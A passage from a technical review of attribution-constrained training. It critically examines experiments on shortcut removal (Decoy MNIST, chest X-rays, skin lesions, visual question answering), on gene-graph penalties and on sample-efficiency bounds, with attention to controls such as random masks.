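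Most of the benefit also disappeared with the weaker penalty that kept accuracy at 92.5%. Erion and colleagues report only small gains in robustness in that case, and penalizing plain gradients gave a small gain too. For handwritten digits, the published article reports that expected gradients were far more robust than plain gradients, but the supplement to the preprint describes the two as similar.

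Accuracy also falls on larger images. Erion and colleagues fine-tuned a network on ImageNet with the smoothness penalty, and its accuracy fell from 70.9% to 69.9% after one pass through the data. After another quarter of a pass with twice the penalty weight, it was 67.4%. The attribution maps became clearer under the method used in the penalty and also under integrated gradients and plain gradients, so the change was not specific to one attribution method.

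### Linked genes and leukaemia drugs

The gene experiment is the better evidence that a constraint can improve prediction on ordinary test data. The task was to predict how well a drug works against a patient's acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, from the patient's gene activity. The label was the drug concentration needed to kill half of the tumour cells. The data covered 30,816 combinations of 218 patients and 145 drugs. Erion and colleagues kept each patient's samples together when they split the data, so the test measured prediction for new patients.

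The researchers first trained an ordinary network with two hidden layers, then trained it for five more passes, alternating between the usual loss and the graph penalty. The links in the graph came from a public database of gene interactions. They repeated this on ten random divisions of the data and compared R², the share of the variation in drug response that the model explains. The constrained networks did significantly better (t = 3.59, P = 0.002), but the gain was modest, as the R² values plotted for all the methods lie between about 0.34 and 0.40.

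Several controls help to identify the cause:

- Replacing the gene graph with a random one that had the same number of links gave no significant gain (P = 0.23).
- Five extra passes without the penalty gave none either (P = 0.76).
- A penalty on the size of all attributions, with no graph, did not help significantly (P = 0.12).
- The same graph penalty on plain gradients was not significantly better than an ordinary network.

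The random graph did not help, so the benefit seems to depend on the graph's biological content and not just on extra regularisation. A linear model also improved substantially when the same graph constrained its weights, which supports this interpretation and shows that the biological knowledge can help without a neural network. The P-values are probably too low, because the statistical test treats the results from the ten divisions as independent even though they reuse the same 218 patients.

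Training with the penalty changed the attributions a great deal. The graph penalty was nearly 100 times lower in the constrained networks, and the genes with the highest attributions were significantly concentrated in 155 known biological pathways, compared with two for the ordinary network. The pathway result is less impressive than it looks because, as Erion and colleagues explain, an ordinary network may use a single gene from each group of correlated genes, while the penalty spreads credit across the group. Whole pathways then rise in the ranking almost automatically. The improvement in R² does not have this problem, but it measures accuracy for new patients, not how accurate the network would be if one gene's measurement were wrong.

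### SHAP-guided boosting

Saadallah applied the entropy and stability penalties to LightGBM, a program that builds a model from many decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. The tests used ten public datasets, five for regression and five for classification, with between 442 and 20,640 examples and at most 30 features. The baselines were ordinary LightGBM and other tree-based methods. For classification, the results included F1, which combines the share of positive predictions that are correct with the share of positive cases found:

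| | Ordinary LightGBM | SHAP-guided LightGBM |
|---|---|---|
| Regression: error (RMSE) | 11.78 | 11.45 |
| Regression: R² | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Regression: entropy | 1.17 | 1.12 |
| Regression: stability | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Classification: F1 | 0.914 | 0.921 |
| Classification: AUC | 0.959 | 0.964 |
| Classification: entropy | 1.83 | 1.65 |
| Classification: stability | 0.865 | 0.860 |

Attributions became somewhat more concentrated, as intended. Stability, where higher is better, fell slightly in both groups, so the stability penalty did not achieve its purpose. The gains in prediction are too small to be strong evidence of improvement. CatBoost, another tree-based method, had an AUC of 0.962 without any attribution penalty, and Saadallah gives no error bars. The regression error combines targets as different as house prices and concrete strength, so the target with the largest numbers can dominate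 it. R², which has no units, did not change.

It is also unclear how the penalty shapes the trees, because the paper says only that the model updates its parameters to minimise the total loss. Gradient descent can use the derivative of an attribution with respect to a network's weights, but the branches of a decision tree do not change smoothly. The paper also suggests that the method reduces overfitting to spurious correlations, but none of its tests includes a shortcut or a distribution shift.

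### Clearer attributions without annotations

Some work aims mainly at better explanations and treats accuracy as something to preserve. Ismail, Feizi and Corrada Bravo (2021), in *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training*, start from the idea that if gradients describe a network faithfully, features with small gradients should be dispensable. For each training example x, their method computes the input gradient, masks the features with the lowest values and runs the network on the result, x̃. The loss is

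ℓ(f(x), y) + λ D_KL(f(x) ‖ f(x̃))

where D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the predicted probabilities change when the features disappear. For images, the method replaced half of the pixels with random values.

Accuracy hardly changed. The supplement by Ismail and colleagues reports that it went from 92.0% to 91.5% on CIFAR-10, from 96.6% to 96.9% on photographs of 260 bird species, and from 88.9% to 89.8% on film reviews, where the test set had only 200 reviews. Each training pass on CIFAR-10 took about three times as long and used twice the memory. The attributions mostly improved. On the film reviews, removing the words with the largest gradients lowered the predicted probability by 0.24 on average, compared with 0.20 after ordinary training. The difference was negligible on a fact-checking dataset (0.008 against 0.007), and on artificial time series most scores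 for transformers, the architecture behind current language models, got slightly worse.

Ismail and colleagues describe the method as regularisation by sparsity, which makes their main test ambiguous. When they removed the highest-scoring pixels from images of handwritten digits, accuracy fell faster after guided training, and they count this as better performance. The attributions may have become better at finding the important pixels, but the network may also have come to depend more on fewer pixels. A user who worries about missing or damaged inputs would want it to depend on more of them.

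Clear attribution maps may not require a special penalty. Labelson, Tripathy and Koo (2021), in *Towards Trustworthy Explanations with Gradient-Based Attribution Methods*, compared regularisation methods on artificial genome data, where the correct attributions were known. Networks that generalised better did not necessarily have better maps, but well-tuned conventional regularisation could provide both good generalisation and clear maps.

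### Over-reliance on a single input

The right constraint depends on what is wrong with the dominant input. If the input is a known shortcut, such as a hospital tag, a mask is the natural choice. A spreading penalty does not distinguish shortcuts from genuine features, and might move reliance onto a shortcut that the model had ignored. If the input is a valid measurement that sometimes fails, a mask would discard useful information. A graph penalty can instead spread reliance to inputs that can replace the measurement, if someone knows which inputs those are, whereas a sparsity penalty makes the problem worse.

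When nobody knows, one option is to reverse the sign of the entropy term. Attanasio, Nozza and colleagues (2022), in *Entropy-based Attention Regularization Frees Unintended Bias Mitigation from Lists*, did this for hate-speech detection, where a classifier may react to a word like "woman" regardless of the rest of the sentence. Their loss is

L_C − α Σ_ℓ H_ℓ

where L_C is the classification loss, α is the penalty weight and H_ℓ is the average entropy of the attention weights in layer ℓ. Training therefore pushes each word's representation to draw on more of the sentence. They tested BERT, a language model, on template sentences in which each identity term appeared equally often in hateful and harmless contexts. For English misogyny data, the AUC on these sentences rose from 0.71 to 0.80, and F1 on ordinary test data rose slightly, from 69.6% to 70.9%. A rival method that penalised a list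 of identity terms reached an AUC of 0.78, but only 0.69 when terms were missing from the list. In Italian, the AUC went from 0.47 to 0.49, no better than guessing. Attention weights are not attributions, since they describe one step inside the network, but the tests on template sentences measure behaviour directly.

Another option is to remove inputs during training. Globerson and Roweis (2006), in *Nightmare at Test Time*, trained linear classifiers against the worst case, in which an adversary deletes the K most helpful features from each example. These are the features with the largest y × wⱼ × xⱼ, where y is +1 or −1, so the adversary deletes the features with the largest attributions in favour of the correct label. In an artificial test with 20 features, a standard classifier's error rose as the most informative feature went missing more often, while the robust classifier's error stayed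 roughly constant. Dekel and Shamir instead capped the size of every weight, which prevents any one weight from dominating.

Random masking is simpler still and needs no attributions. It applies dropout, a standard technique that switches off randomly chosen units of a network during training, to the network's inputs. Suppose that training blanks each input half of the time and doubles it otherwise, so that its average stays the same. For a linear model whose inputs have mean 0 and variance 1, this adds w₁² + w₂² to the expected squared error. In the earlier example, where x₁ had a correlation of 0.8 with the target and the shortcut x₂ equalled the target, the weights change from (0, 1) to about (0.24, 0.40). If x₂ is then missing, the error is 0.68 instead of 1. The shortcut still has the larger weight because random masking treats all inputs alike. But masking does train the model on the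 situation that matters, where the shortcut is missing. A model like x₁x₂, whose equal attributions look safe, would have a high loss whenever either input was blank.

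## Results when the training data contain a shortcut

A mask penalty helps only where the marked input stops predicting the label, so the natural test is to train on data with a shortcut and measure accuracy on data where the shortcut fails. Higher accuracy could mean that the network stopped relying on the shortcut, or that the penalty helped in some other way, such as by reducing overfitting.

### Shortcuts built into the data

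Ross and colleagues added a shortcut to MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Every picture in their version, Decoy MNIST, has a 4 × 4 pixel grey square in a randomly chosen corner. In the training data, the square's shade is 255 − 25y, where y is the digit, so every 3 has a square of shade 180. In the test data, the shades are random. A small network with two hidden layers reached 96% test accuracy on ordinary MNIST but only 55% on Decoy MNIST, although it classified 99.6% of the training pictures correctly. When the annotation mask covered the squares, the penalty restored test accuracy to the ordinary level.

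The penalty also worked on the Iris-Cancer dataset, which joins flower and tumour measurements. The dataset has only 100 examples, so the results are averages over 350 random divisions into training and test data. When the flower features were removed, the ordinary network's accuracy fell from 92% to 81%, while the penalised network's accuracy stayed almost the same.

Both tests measure reliance directly, because they randomise or remove the shortcut. A network that still depended heavily on the grey squares could not reach 96% when their shades are random. But these are also easy cases, because the mask covers the whole shortcut and an engineer could have deleted the four flower columns or blanked the corners instead.

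Rieger and colleagues repeated the Decoy MNIST test with a convolutional network and averaged the results over thirty runs. Accuracy rose from 60.1% to 99.0% with the penalty of Ross and colleagues, 97.8% with expected gradients and 97.2% with CDEP. The methods did much worse when the shortcut was the colour of the digit and the test set inverted the colours. The ordinary network then scored 0.2%, CDEP raised this to 31.0%, and neither gradient penalty did better than the 10% expected from guessing.

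Ross and colleagues also tried to avoid shortcuts without human annotation. They trained a network, marked the inputs with the largest gradients as irrelevant, trained a new network with that mask, and repeated the process. One round was enough to restore normal accuracy on Decoy MNIST, though some later networks went back to using the squares. This works when a network learns the shortcut first. If the first network had learned the correct rule, the procedure would have pushed later networks away from it, so a person still has to choose among the resulting networks.

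### Why a better score needs controls

In the two-feature example, ordinary weight decay produced more than two thirds of the masked penalty's improvement under the shift, even though it uses no information about which input is the shortcut. Comparing the masked penalty only with no penalty would therefore make the mask seem responsible for the whole improvement.

A random-mask control tests whether a gain in accuracy comes from the information in the annotations. Researchers keep the loss, the penalty weight and the training schedule the same, but replace the annotations with random ones. If accuracy rises just as much, the information in the annotations cannot be the reason.

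Masked training tests whether the attributions are needed. Researchers use the correct annotations to scramble or blank the irrelevant pixels in the training images, then train with the ordinary loss and no penalty. If this works as well as the penalty, the annotations are useful but constraining attributions adds nothing, and the engineer can avoid the extra computation of differentiating twice.

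### Chest X-rays from two hospitals

Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) included the masked-training control in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*. They trained ResNet-18 networks on two tasks, with ten random starts for each method. The first task was to detect an enlarged heart in X-rays from two collections, one Spanish (PadChest) and one American (NIH). In the training data, 90% of the ill patients came from PadChest, while in the test data 90% came from NIH. The annotation was a circle that excluded the edges of the image, where images from the two collections visibly differ.

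The second task was to detect pneumonia, and the shortcut was whether the X-rays had passed through the patient from front to back or back to front. The link between this direction and pneumonia again held for 90% of the ill patients in training and was reversed in the test data. For this task, experts had drawn boxes around the signs of disease.

Besides the penalty of Ross and colleagues, the study tested GradMask, which penalises the gradient of the difference between the two class scores. With m equal to 1 inside the relevant region and 0 outside, the added term is

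λ ‖(1 − m) × ∂|ŷ₀ − ŷ₁|/∂x‖₂

Their own method, ActDiff, uses no attributions. It makes a copy x_masked of each image with the pixels outside the region shuffled, and penalises the difference between the internal activations o for the two versions:

λ ‖o(x_masked) − o(x)‖₂

An adversarial variant trains a second network to tell the two sets of activations apart, and trains the classifier to make this impossible. Viviano and colleagues scored each attribution map by taking its highest-scoring pixels, as many as the relevant region contains, and dividing the area shared by these pixels and the region by the total area they cover. The table gives this overlap for integrated gradients.

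| Method | AUC, hospital link | Overlap | AUC, no hospital link | AUC, view link | Overlap | AUC, no view link |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.93 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.76 |
| Masked training | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.08 | 0.50 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.08 | 0.75 |
| Ross penalty | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.93 | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.75 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.02 | 0.60 |
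| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.92 | 0.62 | 0.05 | 0.65 |

With the hospital link, GradMask improved the maps and raised the AUC slightly, by 0.04, as the theory predicts. Masked training raised the AUC more without any penalty, but its results varied a lot between runs. No method came near the AUC of 0.93 that ordinary training reached when there was no link. Differences between the hospitals' images probably extend into the circle, where no mask could exclude them.

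With the view link, the ordinary network ranked patients worse than chance, with an AUC of 0.20. ActDiff raised the AUC to 0.68, although the overlap fell from 0.05 to 0.02. The averaged maps still shifted towards the lungs, so attribution may have moved off the shortcut without falling inside the small boxes that the experts drew. Across all the runs on real X-rays, Viviano and colleagues found no positive correlation between overlap and AUC. They had found a strong positive correlation on artificial pictures, in which the number of crosses determined the class and a box in one corner was the shortcut. Without a shortcut, most methods didn't help or did harm, and ActDiff lowered the AUC by 0.30 in one task and 0.16 in the other.

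ActDiff's large gain probably did not come from its penalty. The appendix describes a second search over a wider range of penalty weights, which selected a λ of about 10⁻¹² for the view link, and the AUC rose to 0.71. A penalty with so small a weight should hardly influence training, although Viviano and colleagues suspect that even a tiny λ has a strong effect on these images. The learning rate is a more likely cause, since it was almost 600 times lower than in ordinary training.

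The study is not a fair test of the Ross penalty either. For both shortcuts, the selected λ was 0.0001, the lowest value in the search range, so the penalty had almost no effect on training. The low AUC of 0.57 with the hospital link may again be due to the learning rate, which was about 12 times lower than in ordinary training.

Viviano and colleagues chose all the settings in the table using validation images in which the link was reversed, as in the test data. They repeated the experiment with validation images that had the same link as the training data, setting λ to 1. ActDiff's gain on the view link disappeared (0.33, against 0.37 for ordinary training). GradMask still reached 0.74 on the hospital link, against 0.64 for ordinary training. Masked training did best on both links, with 0.78 on the hospital link and 0.43 on the view link. They recommend taking validation images from a different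 environment, which does not require knowing exactly what will change.

They also point out that their samples were small, their shifts were large and their data were all medical. They want tests in other settings before anyone concludes that attribution and generalisation are unrelated. A mask cannot remove a shortcut that lies inside the relevant region. Even when the shortcut lies outside that region, a network can learn a filter from pixels inside it and then respond to similar patterns elsewhere in the image.

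### Coloured patches on skin lesions

The skin-cancer images that Rieger and colleagues used for CDEP contain a shortcut that nobody planted. Of 21,654 images, 19,372 show benign lesions, and about half of these include a coloured patch. None of the 2,282 malignant ones do. Rieger and colleagues located the patches automatically by their colour and penalised their contribution. The results are averages over three runs:

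| Training | AUC, images without patches | F1, images without patches | AUC, all images | F1, all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Ordinary, without the patch images | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| Ross penalty | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.44 |
| CDEP | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.94 | 0.60 |

CDEP did best, and after training with it, attribution maps from another method also gave the patches less weight. But leaving the images with patches out of the training data achieved half of the gain in AUC and more than half of the gain in F1.

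The test on images without patches could not have shown a large benefit, because a network that has learned "patch means benign" does not make that mistake when there is no patch. The shortcut is dangerous when a malignant lesion has a patch, but the dataset contains no such images. Ignoring the patch should, if anything, lower the score on the full test set, where the patch still identifies benign lesions, yet CDEP's score was slightly higher. Rieger and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the network generalises better to all images. It also suggests that part of the gain came from something other than removing the shortcut, such as general regularisation. Penalising randomly placed regions as a control would have helped to separate these effects.

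### Boxes around objects in photographs

It is often easier to mark the object that should matter than everything that should not. Rao, Böhle and colleagues (2023), in *Using Explanations to Guide Models*, used the boxes that already exist around objects in two large photo collections, PASCAL VOC and MS COCO. Their "energy" loss is

Ω_energy = − Σ M A⁺ / Σ A⁺

where A⁺ is the positive attribution of each pixel for a class, M is 1 inside the boxes for that class and 0 elsewhere, and the sums run over all pixels. The loss rewards a high share of attribution inside the boxes but does not ask for an even spread there, so the network can ignore the background that a rectangular box always includes. An older alternative, the L1 loss, pushes attribution towards the same high value everywhere in the box.

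On the ordinary test photographs, the F1 score mostly dropped as the share of attribution inside the boxes rose. This trade-off is expected without a shift between training and test data, because an object's surroundings still help to identify it. Some networks improved on both measures, in one case by 7.2 percentage points for the attribution share and 1.4 for F1.

The test under a shift used a version of Waterbirds in which every training image of a landbird has a land background and every waterbird a water background. Only 1% of the training images had boxes. Rao and colleagues guided the networks in two ways. For the bird task, attribution had to fall inside the box, and for the background task it had to fall outside. Accuracy, in per cent and averaged over four runs, was:

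| Loss | Bird task, waterbirds on land | Bird task, all images | Background task, waterbirds on land | Background task, all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 43.4 | 68.7 | 56.6 | 80.1 |
| Energy | 56.1 | 71.2 | 62.8 | 83.6 |
| L1 | 51.1 | 69.5 | 58.8 | 82.2 |

This design works much like a random-mask control. Bird and background always agree in the training data, so the labels are the same whether the task is to classify the bird or the background, and only the boxes indicate which to use. Without guidance, the networks assigned 43.4% of the waterbirds on land to the "water" class. With the energy loss, this rose to 56.1% when the boxes marked the bird and fell to 37.2% when they marked the background. General regularisation would hardly push networks in opposite directions, so the placement of the boxes must have changed what the networks relied on. The change was incomplete,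 though, since 56.1% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

### Masks that a network learns for itself

Annotation is expensive, so *From Attribution to Action* (Hong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains a second network, the masker, to produce the masks. The method, ALIGN, alternates between two steps. The first trains the masker to highlight a part of the image such that the classifier is confident about the correct class when it sees only that part, and not when it sees only the rest. Further loss terms keep the mask small and smooth. The second step trains the classifier to predict the label and to match its attributions to the mask.

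ALIGN was tested on VLCS, which combines four photo collections with five shared classes, and on Terra Incognita, which contains animal pictures from four locations. For VLCS, models were trained on one collection and tested on each of the others, giving twelve combinations. ALIGN was more accurate than ordinary training in eight of them, and its average accuracy was 65.9%, compared with 64.6% for ordinary training. The differences range from a gain of 6.6 percentage points to a loss of 7.6, and are reported without error bars. For Terra Incognita, the published accuracies average 81.0% with ALIGN and 78.9% with ordinary training, but they are for training and testing at the same location, so they give little evidence about how either method handles a change of location.

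The quality of the masks matters. When Hong and colleagues replaced the learned masks with ones from SAM, a general-purpose segmentation model, accuracy on all four VLCS collections was lower than with no attribution guidance at all. The drop was negligible on Caltech101, but on LabelMe accuracy fell from 80.3% to 77.7%. They write that the SAM masks helped, but their own accuracy figures for VLCS contradict this. Learned masks did better, but they have a weakness that human masks do not. The masker learns from the classifier's predictions, so if the classifier recognises boats by the water around them, a mask that highlights the water will satisfy the first step. The method has no way to identify a feature as a shortcut. Hong and colleagues also did not test random masks, so the small average gain could be a regularising effect.

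### Questions about pictures

The most thorough use of random-mask controls comes from visual question answering, in which a model answers questions about pictures. The shortcut is that a model can often guess the answer from the type of question without using the picture. The VQA-CP dataset exposes this because the common answers to each type of question differ between the training and test data.

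Two methods, HINT and SCR, had raised accuracy on this dataset by 8 to 10 percentage points. Both use human annotations of the relevant image regions. HINT penalises a model when its gradients rank the regions differently from people, and SCR penalises it when an unimportant region influences the correct answer more than an important one. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, repeated the training with wrong annotations. Accuracy, in per cent and averaged over five runs, was:

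| Regions marked as important | HINT, training data | HINT, test data | SCR, training data | SCR, test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 84.0 | 40.1 | 84.0 | 40.1 |
| Relevant | 73.9 | 48.2 | 75.9 | 49.1 |
| Irrelevant | 71.2 | 48.0 | 75.7 | 49.2 |
| Random | 72.0 | 48.1 | 70.0 | 49.1 |
| Random, changed on every pass | 71.9 | 48.1 | 69.6 | 49.2 |

Irrelevant regions helped as much as relevant ones. Shrestha and colleagues concluded that the penalties work by reducing the model's reliance on which answers were common in training. To test this, they dropped the regions and added a term that pushes the scores of all answers, including correct ones, towards zero. Applying this term to only 1% of the training data gave an accuracy of 48.9%.

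The models' attributions matched the relevant regions better after training with correct annotations than with wrong ones. But for 70% of HINT's correct answers and 80% of SCR's, the region that most influenced the answer was not among the three most relevant.

Shrestha and colleagues also treat the drop in training accuracy as a warning sign, because a model that really used the picture should do well on both sets. This is much weaker evidence than the wrong annotations, because removing a shortcut normally lowers training accuracy even when the method works as intended, as in the two-feature example.

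Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022), in *VISFIS*, replied with a method that passes the same control. VisFIS adds four terms to the usual loss. The model should answer correctly when it sees only the important regions, be uncertain when it sees only the unimportant ones, give unimportant regions no attribution, and match its attributions to the human annotations overall. Accuracy on test data with shifted answers, in per cent, was:

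| Training | CLEVR-XAI (artificial scenes) | GQA (photographs) | VQA-HAT (photographs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 36.8 | 31.8 | 28.8 |
| Randomly hidden regions | 39.1 | 31.7 | 29.3 |
| VisFIS with random annotations | 33.3 | 29.9 | 27.5 |
| VisFIS | 43.8 | 34.9 | 31.2 |

VisFIS did worse than ordinary training when the annotations were random, so the human annotations were responsible for the gain. Some of that gain came from training on the important regions alone, a form of masked training that does not constrain attributions. On CLEVR-XAI, this scored 40.9%, while matching attributions to the annotations scored 41.6% and penalising attributions on unimportant regions scored only 38.9%. The older methods did not clearly beat ordinary training on this dataset. HINT's penalty scored 38.0% and GradMask 37.5%, with an uncertainty of about one point either way.

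Poor image data may have hidden some of the benefit in earlier studies. Most of these models take as input a list of objects that a detector has found in the image, rather than the image itself. Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, checked the GQA data and found that this list contained all the relevant information for only 30% of the training questions. A penalty cannot make a model use an object that is absent from its input. The usual way of marking relevant objects, by their location, also marked more than twice as many as really matched. In the standard set-up, VisFIS raised accuracy under the shift from 43.2% to 44.1%. When Reich and Schultz added the missing objects to the training data and marked the relevant ones correctly, VisFIS raised it from 45.4% to 48.7%. Similar data problems might partly explain why relevant and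 random regions did equally well for Shrestha and colleagues, but they used different data, so this is a guess.

On CLEVR-XAI, VisFIS raised accuracy under the shift by seven percentage points, but the model's attributions did not match human annotations more closely. The rank correlation between attributions and annotations was 0.29 after ordinary training and 0.23 after VisFIS. Across all the models that Ying and colleagues trained on these data, the correlation between accuracy and how closely their attributions matched the annotations was only 0.14.

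For single predictions, Ying and colleagues found a much closer relationship between correctness and agreement with human attributions, but only where the model's attributions were faithful. Attributions counted as faithful if keeping or removing the highest-scoring regions changed the model's confidence as expected from the scores. Among the most faithful explanations, a prediction was correct about 90% of the time when the attributions agreed perfectly with the human ones and about 12.5% of the time when they disagreed completely. Among the least faithful, agreement made almost no difference. Ying and colleagues therefore suggest that the annotations help by making faithful explanations more human-like, though they note that these patterns may not be causal.

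They also tested whether measures of good reasoning, such as being unaffected by changes to unimportant regions, could predict a model's accuracy under the shift. Accuracy on ordinary test data alone had a correlation of 0.86 with accuracy under the shift, and adding the reasoning measures did not improve the prediction.

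## Results when training data are scarce

When the training set is small, a constraint can raise accuracy even on new data that are just like the training data, whereas a mask that covers a shortcut helps only if the shortcut stops working. The two-feature example could not show this benefit because it assumed unlimited data. A flexible model can fit a small training set in many ways, most of which rely on coincidences that will not recur. A constraint rules out some of these using knowledge that the labels don't contain.

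Linear regression shows the size of the effect. Suppose that a model has p independent, normally distributed inputs and that the target contains unpredictable noise with a variance of 1. An ordinary least-squares fit to n examples then has an expected squared error on new data of

(n − 1) / (n − p − 1)

The table compares a model that uses all ten available inputs with one that a constraint limits to two. The last column covers the case where the constraint is slightly wrong because the eight excluded inputs together account for an additional variance of 0.1.

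| Training examples | All ten inputs | Two inputs, the rest irrelevant | Two inputs, the rest slightly useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.11 | 1.12 | 1.23 |
| 50 | 1.26 | 1.04 | 1.15 |
| 100 | 1.11 | 1.02 | 1.12 |
| 1,000 | 1.01 | 1.00 | 1.10 |

The correct constraint nearly halves the error with 20 examples but makes almost no difference with 1,000. The slightly wrong constraint also reduces the error with fewer than 91 examples. Beyond that it increases the error, and adding more data does not correct this.

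### A bound on the error

Pukdee, Sam and colleagues (2023), in *Learning with Explanation Constraints*, turn this argument into a theorem about classifiers. Let H be the set of all models that training could produce, and let φ(h, x) measure how badly model h violates the constraint on input x, with 0 meaning that h satisfies it. H_τ is the subset of models whose average violation is at most τ. The training data consist of n labelled examples and k examples on which someone has specified the constraint. If h has the lowest training error among the models whose average violation on those k examples is at most τ, then with probability at least 1 − δ

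err(h) ≤ err(h*) + 2Rₙ(H_{τ+ε}) + 2√(ln(4/δ) / 2n)

Here err is the error rate on new data and h* is the best model in H_{τ−ε}. The Rademacher complexity Rₙ measures how closely the models in a set can match random labels on n examples. A set with high complexity can fit noise, so low training error is weak evidence of low error on new data. The margin ε is needed because k examples give only an estimate of the average violation. If the constraint is simple enough to learn from examples, ε shrinks as k grows.

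The standard bound without a constraint has the same form but uses all of H instead of the subsets. Shrinking the set can lower the complexity term but never raise it. It can also exclude the best model, which raises err(h*). The theorem does not require the best model to satisfy the constraint, so it also covers constraints based on imperfect knowledge.

The bound also assumes that both sets of examples come from the same distribution as the data the model will meet, so it offers no protection against a shortcut that fails later. Training must also find the constrained model with the lowest error, but Pukdee and colleagues note that adding a penalty to a neural network's loss does not generally achieve this. The constraint must carry over to new inputs too, which it would not do if annotators' marks followed no common pattern across images. Finally, the bound is an upper limit on the error,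 so reducing it does not guarantee a lower error.

For linear models, the theorem shows that if the inputs are spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere and the direction of the correct weights is known to within an angle τ, the complexity falls to about sin τ times its original value. An angle of 30° halves it, which is equivalent to having four times as many labels, because complexity falls with the square root of the number of labels. For a network with one hidden layer, the constraint keeps the input gradient within τ of a known network's gradient almost everywhere. The result improves on the standard bound only if τ is below two thirds of the average weight per hidden unit. Both cases assume far more knowledge than a mask provides, because a mask doesn't specify how the relevant inputs affect the output.

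The benefit fades as labels accumulate, because the complexity of both sets approaches zero. Any cost of having excluded the best model remains.

Pukdee and colleagues also ran an experiment in which the constraint supplied the exact gradient of a linear function. This left only the intercept to learn, so the constraint was almost certain to help. A harder test used YouTube comments and Yelp reviews. The constraint's target was the approximate gradient of a crude rule, such as "a review containing the word 'delicious' is positive". Their method finds a second model that satisfies the constraint and agrees with the current model on unlabelled texts, then trains the current model on the labels and the second model's predictions, and repeats both steps. Over 40 repetitions of the experiment, it beat the alternatives at most training-set sizes. One alternative was self-training, which uses the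 unlabelled texts without the constraint, so the crude rule seems to have contributed to the gain. Another was a direct penalty much like that of Ross and colleagues, and its weaker results show that part of the gain depends on how training enforces the constraint.

### Coloured squares

The largest reduction in the labels needed comes from Ross and colleagues' experiment with colour images. Each image has 5 × 5 pixels, each in one of four colours. In one class, the four corners share a colour and the three pixels at the top middle all have different colours. In the other class, neither is true, so a network can use either rule to tell the classes apart. The remaining 18 pixels are irrelevant.

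The network needed almost 10,000 examples to reach 95% accuracy without a mask, but fewer than 100 when the mask covered everything except the corners. This is plausible because the corners of an image in the first class can have only four patterns, one for each colour, and a network that uses only the corners will soon have been trained on all four.

Three other masks complicate the result. Covering only the top-middle pixels helped, and so did covering everything except them. But covering only the corners lowered accuracy until the training set was large enough. Ross and colleagues suggest that the top-middle rule is harder to learn, since three different colours can appear in 24 arrangements. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the mask that left only the top-middle pixels uncovered pushed the network towards the same rule and still helped. Unlike the corner mask, it also covered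 the 18 irrelevant pixels. Covering only the corners blocks an easy, valid rule without discouraging the network from using the irrelevant pixels.

The training and test data in this experiment had the same distribution, so the gain comes from needing fewer labels rather than from avoiding a shortcut. But the mask contained much of the answer, and the experiment has no control trained on masked inputs, such as an ordinary network given only the four corner pixels.

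### One hundred patients

In medicine it is more realistic to know that a few measurements probably matter without knowing which. Erion and colleagues tested their sparsity constraint, which rewards a high Gini coefficient of the attributions, on data from a US health survey of 13,000 people. They used 35 variables, such as age, vital signs and blood tests, to predict whether a person would still be alive ten years later. They drew 100 people for training and 100 for choosing the penalty weight, tested on the rest, and repeated this 200 times.

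The sparsity constraint gave the highest average AUC of the methods in the main comparison, and the sparsest models. Erion and colleagues report the AUCs only as bars in a chart whose scale runs from 0.625 to 0.775, so the gap between the best and worst methods is at most about 0.15. The supplement gives the test statistic T for each comparison. T grows with the number of repetitions, so a large value does not by itself mean a large gain. Dividing T by √200 gives the average gain in standard deviations of the difference between two methods. If those differences are roughly normally distributed, this standardized gain indicates how often the constraint would give the higher AUC on a single sample of patients.

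| Compared with | T | Average gain, in standard deviations | Samples on which the sparsity constraint wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty on all weights | 4.3 | 0.31 | 62% |
| Sparse group lasso on all weights | 5.5 | 0.39 | 65% |
| L1 penalty on expected gradients | 11.5 | 0.81 | 79% |
| L2 penalty on all weights | 13.1 | 0.92 | 82% |
| Gini penalty on input gradients | 15.1 | 1.07 | 86% |
| Dropout | 17.1 | 1.21 | 89% |
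| L1 penalty on input gradients | 18.3 | 1.29 | 90% |
| No regularisation | 22.2 | 1.57 | 94% |

The L2 penalty on the weights is ordinary weight decay. Sparse group lasso combines the L1 penalty with a term that shrinks all the weights from a given input as a group.

The constraint clearly beat L2, dropout and no regularisation. Its lead over an ordinary L1 penalty on the weights, which uses no attributions, was much smaller. On a single sample of 100 patients, the L1 weight penalty would still beat the constraint more than a third of the time. It also did much better than several penalties that do use attributions. So in this experiment the preference for few inputs can account for much of the improvement, and expressing it through attributions adds a modest but statistically solid gain. That gain seems to depend on combining the Gini penalty with expected gradients, since the Gini penalty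 on plain gradients and the L1 penalty on expected gradients both fell well short of the constraint.

The comparison is fair in that nearly every method had its regularisation strength tuned over the same 121 values on the same 100 validation patients. The unregularised network had nothing to tune, so it gained nothing from those patients, whereas in practice someone with 200 labelled patients would train on more than 100 of them. All the methods also used the same network, which has about 130,000 weights. The experiment does not include logistic regression, which would have about 120 weights on the same data and would be a natural competitor with only 100 training patients.

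A sparsity constraint probably suits predicting ten-year survival, because age alone predicts much of it. If the useful information were spread across many variables, the same constraint would exclude good models, as in the last column of the regression example. The experiment also did not test how well the sparse models perform when one of their few inputs is missing.

### Importance scores from a language model

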